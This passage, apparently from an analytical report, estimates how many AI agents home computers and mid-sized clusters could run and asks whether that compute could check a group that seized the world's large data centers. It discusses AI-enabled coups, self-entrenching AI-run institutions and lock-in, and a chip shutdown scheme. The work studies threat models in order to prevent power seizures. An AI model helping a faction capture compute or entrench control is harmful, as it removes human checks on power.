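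Machines in the same room do much better. In December 2025 the engineer Jeff Geerling connected four Mac Studios, which cost about $40,000 and had 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, and ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking at nearly 30 tokens per second. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about three times as many parameters per token, so a slightly larger set of Macs might run it at 9 tokens per second. A few wealthy enthusiasts could therefore run one of the world's best models slowly at home, but there are too few of them to make much difference to the total.

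### How many agents the scattered hardware could run

An estimate of the number of agents needs a standard speed. Assume that each agent writes 50 tokens per second, which a good gaming card can easily manage with gpt-oss-20b. The other assumptions are:

- There are 250 million AI-capable personal computers in the world, and 10 to 30% of them have enough memory and speed for a 20-billion-parameter model. Each runs one agent.
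- Data-center chips write 2,000 to 4,000 tokens per second per H100-equivalent with the same model, and 50 to 100% of the chips are available for agents.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 29 times as much arithmetic per token as gpt-oss-20b, so a data center can run one twenty-ninth as many agents with it.

| | Large data centers | Mid-sized clusters | Consumer computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in September 2026 | 30 to 38 million H100-equivalents | 2 to 10 million H100-equivalents | 250 million computers |
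| Agents using gpt-oss-20b | 600 million to 3 billion | 40 to 800 million | 25 to 75 million |
| Agents using Kimi K3.1 Pro | 20 to 105 million | 1 to 28 million | Very few |

The share of computers with enough memory is the weakest of these assumptions. The data-center figures are also rough, because fewer agents fit in a batch when their caches are long, and a model split over many chips loses some time to communication.

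The figure for consumer computers is an upper limit that assumes every capable machine is switched on and running an agent. If 5 to 25% were running one at any moment, there would be about 1 to 19 million agents worldwide. The United States has perhaps a quarter of the capable machines, or 6 to 19 million. Confiscating 30 to 70% of those would leave between 2 and 13 million, including machines whose owners never use them for AI.

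The millions of agents that home computers could run would be a lot by the standards of any human organization, but the owner of the large data centers could run tens of times as many copies of the same small model, or a similar number of copies of a much stronger one. Mid-sized clusters could probably run more agents than all the world's home computers, and they can run the strongest open-weight models at full speed, which home computers can't. A consolidator would therefore lose more by missing those clusters than by missing gaming cards, for inference as well as training.

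## Arguments about whether the remaining compute would matter

Home computers and mid-sized clusters that escaped a seizure could run millions of AI agents, while the owner of the large data centers could run hundreds of millions. People who accept those numbers can still disagree about whether the smaller group of agents would limit anyone's power, because they may be using different tests.

### The relative and absolute tests

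The relative test compares the AI labor outside a consolidator's control with the AI labor inside it. It suits contests, such as a war or a race to build a better model, where each side's result depends on the other's strength. The absolute test is whether the remaining AI labor is enough for a particular task, however much the consolidator has. For example, the compute a family needs to translate a foreign newspaper doesn't increase when someone else builds another data center.

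Consumer hardware does badly on the relative test. On middle estimates for September 2026, the world's large data centers have about 34 million H100-equivalents, while all consumer computers together do as much inference as 1.2 million H100s. The ratio is 28 to 1, without counting the better models that only the data centers can run.

The same hardware looks ample for some fixed tasks. Suppose someone uses 5,000 tokens a day to ask a private adviser about a contract, a medicine or an official order. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b generates 140 tokens per second on a good gaming card, so this takes 36 seconds. One card running day and night could serve 2,400 people, and 100,000 cards could serve 240 million. Even a fairly successful confiscation would probably leave about 2 million American machines that can run this model, twenty times the 100,000 needed. But the owners would have to share them over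 a network that the consolidator might watch or cut.

Tasks that could check a ruler's power differ in how much the ruler can make them harder:

| Task | What the AI does | Can the consolidator raise the amount of AI labor needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Answers questions without leaving a record on someone else's server | Hardly |
| Translation | Translates a 100,000-word book in about a quarter of an hour on one card | Hardly |
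| Exposing abuses | Searches leaked documents and compares them with public records | Partly, by spreading forgeries |
| Coordination | Drafts plans, summarizes discussions, matches volunteers to jobs | Partly, by watching networks and sending in false volunteers |
| Defending computers | Finds and repairs flaws before an attacker uses them | Yes, by attacking with better models |

Defending computers is a contest, so the relative test applies to it too. The defenders have one advantage, since a group with a single good cluster can find a flaw, repair it and send the repair to millions of machines. But they still need a model that can find the flaws the attacker's model can find.

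AI labor is often not the bottleneck in exposing abuses or in coordination. A home computer usefully lets a whistleblower search files without uploading them to a company that the government controls, but people still have to obtain the files and take the risk of publishing them.

### Rulers who no longer need people

One argument that the remaining compute would not matter draws on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people trying to seize power have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI that can do those jobs would remove that check. One of their main worries is that a small group could get exclusive access to the most capable systems, and capturing every large data center would come close to giving a group that access. If AI labor replaces human labor in armies, police forces and offices,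 power will depend on how much AI labor each side has and how good it is. A side with 28 times as much AI labor, and better models, would then be very likely to win.

The argument also undermines the absolute test. Private advice, translation and reports of abuses limit a ruler because they help people decide to protest, resign, strike or vote. If the ruler can manage without soldiers, taxpayers and voters, well-informed citizens have much less to withhold. Advice, translation and reports would still be useful to them, but might no longer limit the ruler.

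However, a consolidator would need many people during the seizure. Police would have to search homes, technicians would have to keep the captured sites running, and judges and legislators would have to cooperate or stay quiet. AI on scattered hardware could help these people compare information and refuse to take part. It would therefore matter most during the seizure, and less as machines took over their jobs. Nobody knows how long that would take, though physical work such as searching homes might need people for longer than office work.

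Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent parties access to powerful AI capabilities, so that no single group has them alone. A court or legislature with its own mid-sized cluster would fit that advice better than a million gaming computers, because it would have legal authority as well as compute.

### How a small lead can grow

A consolidator's lead would matter more if it grew by itself. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, he said, the ratio increases, and a sudden breakthrough could let whoever finds it first pull away from the others.

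The same lag in months puts home users further behind when AI improves faster. Suppose they are always six months behind. If the productivity of AI doubles once a year, the leader's systems are 1.4 times as productive as theirs. If it doubles every two months, the leader's systems are eight times as productive. Multiplying by the leader's 28-to-1 advantage in compute gives a combined advantage of about 40 to 1 in the slow case and 230 to 1 in the fast one. This estimate is crude because many tasks do not go 28 times better with 28 times as many agents. It is also unclear what the ratios imply, since no one has measured the ratio at which a lead becomes decisive.

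Scott Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, expects something like the fast case. He helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He thinks the transition to superintelligence could take a single year, driven mostly by better software, and that open models would then lag too far behind to act as a check on the leading systems. So far the best open-weight models have stayed about four months behind the best closed ones, and models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card perhaps six months to a year behind. Those lags are short by the standards of ordinary politics, but a home user who was a year behind would miss the whole of a one-year transition.

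A consolidator that won might also be able to keep its position. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in*, that advanced AI would make extreme "lock-in" possible, meaning that one set of rulers or values becomes very hard to displace. Human institutions change as their leaders die and successors reinterpret the rules. An AI-run institution could store exact copies of its goals in many places, correct any errors in them, and use AI systems to carry out those goals for millions of years or more. The remaining threat would be a rival strong enough to overthrow it from outside. Scattered home computers do not look strong enough to do that, although a new institution might be much easier to stop in its first years than later.

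### Buterin's case for scattered defense

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that the weaker side can do much better than the AI 2027 scenario assumes. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while hardly changing everyone else's defenses. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can surely install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

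Buterin's main example is an attack with engineered diseases. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, fast tests that lead infected people to stay home could cut it threefold, and a stronger immune response could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so this would bring that number to one or less and the disease would stop spreading. The factors are his guesses, and an engineered disease might be worse than measles. But his argument doesn't require a perfect defense, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI or a government that already has a strong position to lose.

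That reasoning sets a much lower bar than matching the leader, so it supports the absolute test. Buterin adds three conditions, however, and a consolidator that had seized most of the world's compute would threaten each of them:

- Local authorities, and not the leader's puppets, have to run physical security. A government that can confiscate chips across its territory already controls most of the police there, so this condition would probably hold only abroad.
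- The leader must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once. Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with good AI tools can find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. He concedes that an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws in the short term. A seizure could create exactly this situation.
- The leader must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. Buterin wants people to have local AI that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation.

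His optimism about software rests partly on a trend of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, which is weak support for such a large claim. He admits that many security experts disagree with him.

Local AI is most directly relevant to the hardware that a seizure would miss. Buterin thinks everyone facing a superhuman persuader should have an analyzer that works for them and is only slightly weaker than the persuader. Universal adoption would be hard, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers who make important decisions. A few thousand servers could cover these people. Judging someone else's argument may also take less ability than inventing it.

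It is difficult to find an analyzer that is both trustworthy and nearly as good as the persuader. If the leading companies have merged, or one government has taken them all over, there may be no independent developer close behind. A foreign rival's model might be strong enough, but politicians would have good reason to suspect that it served the rival's interests. The models already on home computers would be independent of the consolidator, but they would fall further behind each month. Buterin does not estimate how large the gap can become before the analyzer stops helping.

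Buterin accepts that the gap matters, writing that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least partly keeps up. A consolidator that captured every large data center and kept improving its models would be trying to create that situation. His essay is therefore a strong argument for preventing a seizure, but a weaker one for expecting people to be able to defend themselves after one succeeded.

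He also objects on political grounds to putting so much power in one place. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he distinguishes three centers of power: the state, corporations and civil society. A government that took the hyperscalers' chips would combine the first two. Civil society would then have only the chips in homes, universities and small companies.

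### What collectively owned models could add

Kryś and colleagues argue more cautiously that wide access to AI could protect individuals and nations from losing their economic and political influence, and that cheap models owned by their users could provide that access. Such models might have an advantage over those of large companies in some uses. People who refuse to give a company their private conversations or car data might let a shared model learn from that data if it never left their machines, and the model could then be better suited to local needs.

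Those who argue that scattered hardware would matter concede that hyperscalers can copy any useful training method and that few people can afford the chips to run many copies of an open-weight model. Decentralized training also has much less funding. Kryś and colleagues estimated that its main start-ups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, while Epoch AI expects the world's spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

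A decentralized network could be hard to switch off. Kryś and colleagues describe a design in which each machine deals directly with the others, new machines join without anyone's approval, and the rest reorganize when one fails. With no central operator, a government would have no obvious company or server to shut down. No training network had fully achieved this design when they wrote, and the large runs in 2026 still relied on central services. They worry that nobody could switch off a dangerous model on such a network either, but they don't take a position on whether decentralized AI is good overall.

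One view is that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the best systems and good defenses exist. A consolidator might reason similarly and decide that home computers were too weak to be worth confiscating. People would then keep their private AI advisers and translators because these posed no threat to its rule.

### Rival states as the counterweight

Some people doubt that scattered hardware would restrain a consolidator and think only another state's large clusters would. A state can combine AI with an army, a police force, factories and sometimes nuclear weapons. It can also protect its data centers, while the owner of a gaming computer can only hide the machine.

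Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz as saying that only around a dozen companies own enough data-center compute to train frontier models, even if they combine several sites. The largest of these companies are American, so most would be within the US government's legal reach if it were the one consolidating compute.

That would leave China, whose tenth of the world's AI compute was about 4 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. This was enough to run perhaps 3 to 11 million agents with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model. The world's home computers could run more agents if every capable machine were switched on, but only with much weaker models. An American consolidator would still have seven to nine times as much compute as China. This would be a large disadvantage for China under the relative test, though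 nuclear weapons could deter an attack even from a state with much more AI. Alexander's view is less reassuring, because he compares the advantage of getting superintelligence first to that of getting nuclear weapons first.

A rival state would also do little directly for people living under the consolidator. A dissident in Ohio can't use a data center in Inner Mongolia if the American government blocks the connection. The rival could help indirectly by training new models and publishing the weights, which people could smuggle in and run at home. Scattered hardware would then matter much more than it would alone, because the models it runs would keep improving. But the rival would publish only what suited it and could build its own propaganda into the models.

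The analysis changes greatly if the consolidator is a group of states. The table uses the earlier estimates that the United States has legal reach over 72 to 90% of the world's data-center compute and China over about 10%.

| Consolidator | Data-center compute beyond its reach | Largest remaining holder |
|---|---|---|
| China alone | About 90% | United States |
| United States alone | 10 to 28% | China |
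| United States and China together | 0 to 18% | No single large rival |

Rival clusters would offer little hope against a coalition of the United States and China, because other countries' data centers would be small by comparison and American companies own many of them. The coalition would also be close to the situation that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider most favorable to lock-in, in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution that can defend itself.

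The coalition's members could still restrain each other if each kept its chips on its own land. China could leave with its 4 million H100-equivalents, and fear of a breakup might moderate what the partners did together. If they moved the chips to shared sites under one command, that restraint would mostly disappear. In either case, the two governments might agree to keep AI away from their own citizens, leaving only home computers and undiscovered small clusters outside their control.

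### Capturing large sites or destroying them

The effect on scattered hardware depends on whether the large sites survive. The worked example below is this report's own reasoning. It assumes the consolidator starts with 10 million H100-equivalents, an invented number, and uses middle estimates for everything else. It counts consumer hardware at its useful speed for inference.

| Million H100-equivalents | Before | Others' large sites captured | Others' large sites destroyed | All large sites destroyed |
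|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidator's large sites | 10 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| Others' large sites | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-sized clusters | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Consumer hardware | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 41.2 | 41.2 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| Consumer share of total | 3% | 3% | 7% | 17% |

Capture changes who owns the compute but not the total, so the share in private homes stays at 3%. Destruction reduces the total, which raises the share of those same home computers to 7%. If the consolidator's own sites are also destroyed, perhaps in a war where both sides use drones and missiles, home computers make up 17% of what remains and mid-sized clusters the other 83%.

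Consumer hardware starts with 12% as much computing power as the consolidator alone. Capturing other people's data centers reduces this to 3.5%, while destroying them leaves it at 12%. Home users gain on the consolidator only if its own data centers are damaged too.

On the absolute test, neither the destruction nor the capture of data centers changes what a home computer can do for its owner, as long as the electricity stays on. A war that destroyed data centers might well damage the power grid. It would also end the online services most people use, and many more people would then need help from the machines that still worked. Capture is worse than destruction for anyone defending a computer, because the consolidator could use all 34 million H100-equivalents to look for flaws, guess passwords and search for hidden clusters.

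A worldwide shutdown would leave home users with an even larger share of the remaining compute, because nobody would have data centers. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposes preparing for one as an emergency measure that could reduce the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Consumer devices would be exempt, but new industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A signature would work for every chip or for none, so no government could keep only its own chips running.

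His range looks about right for inference. If all data-center chips stopped and consumer devices kept running, the useful total in the example would fall by 97%. The total rated speed would fall by only about two thirds, because consumer hardware is rated at about 20 million H100-equivalents. But it would be many years before the shutdown could work this well, because chips already in use have no such lock.

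Buterin's willingness to exempt consumer devices fits with his hopes for local AI. The remaining few percent of compute would be too little to continue the most dangerous research at full speed, but enough to give very many people a private assistant.

### More data centers and more efficient AI

Two trends are pulling the tests in opposite directions. Data-center compute is growing much faster than the combined speed of home computers, while better methods keep reducing the compute that a fixed task requires. A simple formula for each test shows which trend affects it:

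*Relative test = (remaining compute × efficiency) ÷ (consolidator's compute × efficiency)*

*Absolute test = (remaining compute × efficiency) ÷ (compute the task needs at today's efficiency)*

If both sides have the same methods, efficiency doesn't affect how they compare, and only their amounts of compute matter. If consumer hardware grows by 30% a year and data-center hardware keeps growing 2.5-fold, the ratio of consumer compute to data-center compute falls by almost half every year. Starting at 3.5% of the compute in large data centers, consumer hardware would have about 0.5% after three years.

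Growth in data centers may slow. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that spending will keep rising rapidly after 2026, since spending already approaches 1% of the world's economic output. But even with flat spending, the stock of AI chips would grow from 50 million H100-equivalents to about 89 million in 2027 and 140 million in 2028, faster than the assumed growth in consumer hardware. This estimate assumes that sales kept up their earlier pace in 2026, which would put that year's purchases at roughly 30 million H100-equivalents, and that chips keep becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, the rate Epoch AI finds.

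The absolute test gets easier to pass over time. If training methods keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability will fall 27-fold in three years. A task that is too hard for a gaming computer today may be easy for the same computer in 2028, even if data centers are much larger by then.

Epoch AI expects such gains to keep decentralized training from falling too far behind the frontier. They will let volunteers train models that once required a large company. But the gains alone don't close the gap with data centers that use the same methods, and a consolidator could use everyone else's discoveries while keeping its own secret.

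A seizure could also stop home users from benefiting from further gains in efficiency. Those gains reach a gaming computer mainly when somebody trains a new small model and publishes it, and the companies that do this depend on large or mid-sized clusters. If a consolidator took those clusters or forbade publication, home users would still have the models they had already downloaded. These would translate and answer questions as well as before, but they would contain no information about later events and would become less useful against new kinds of attack.
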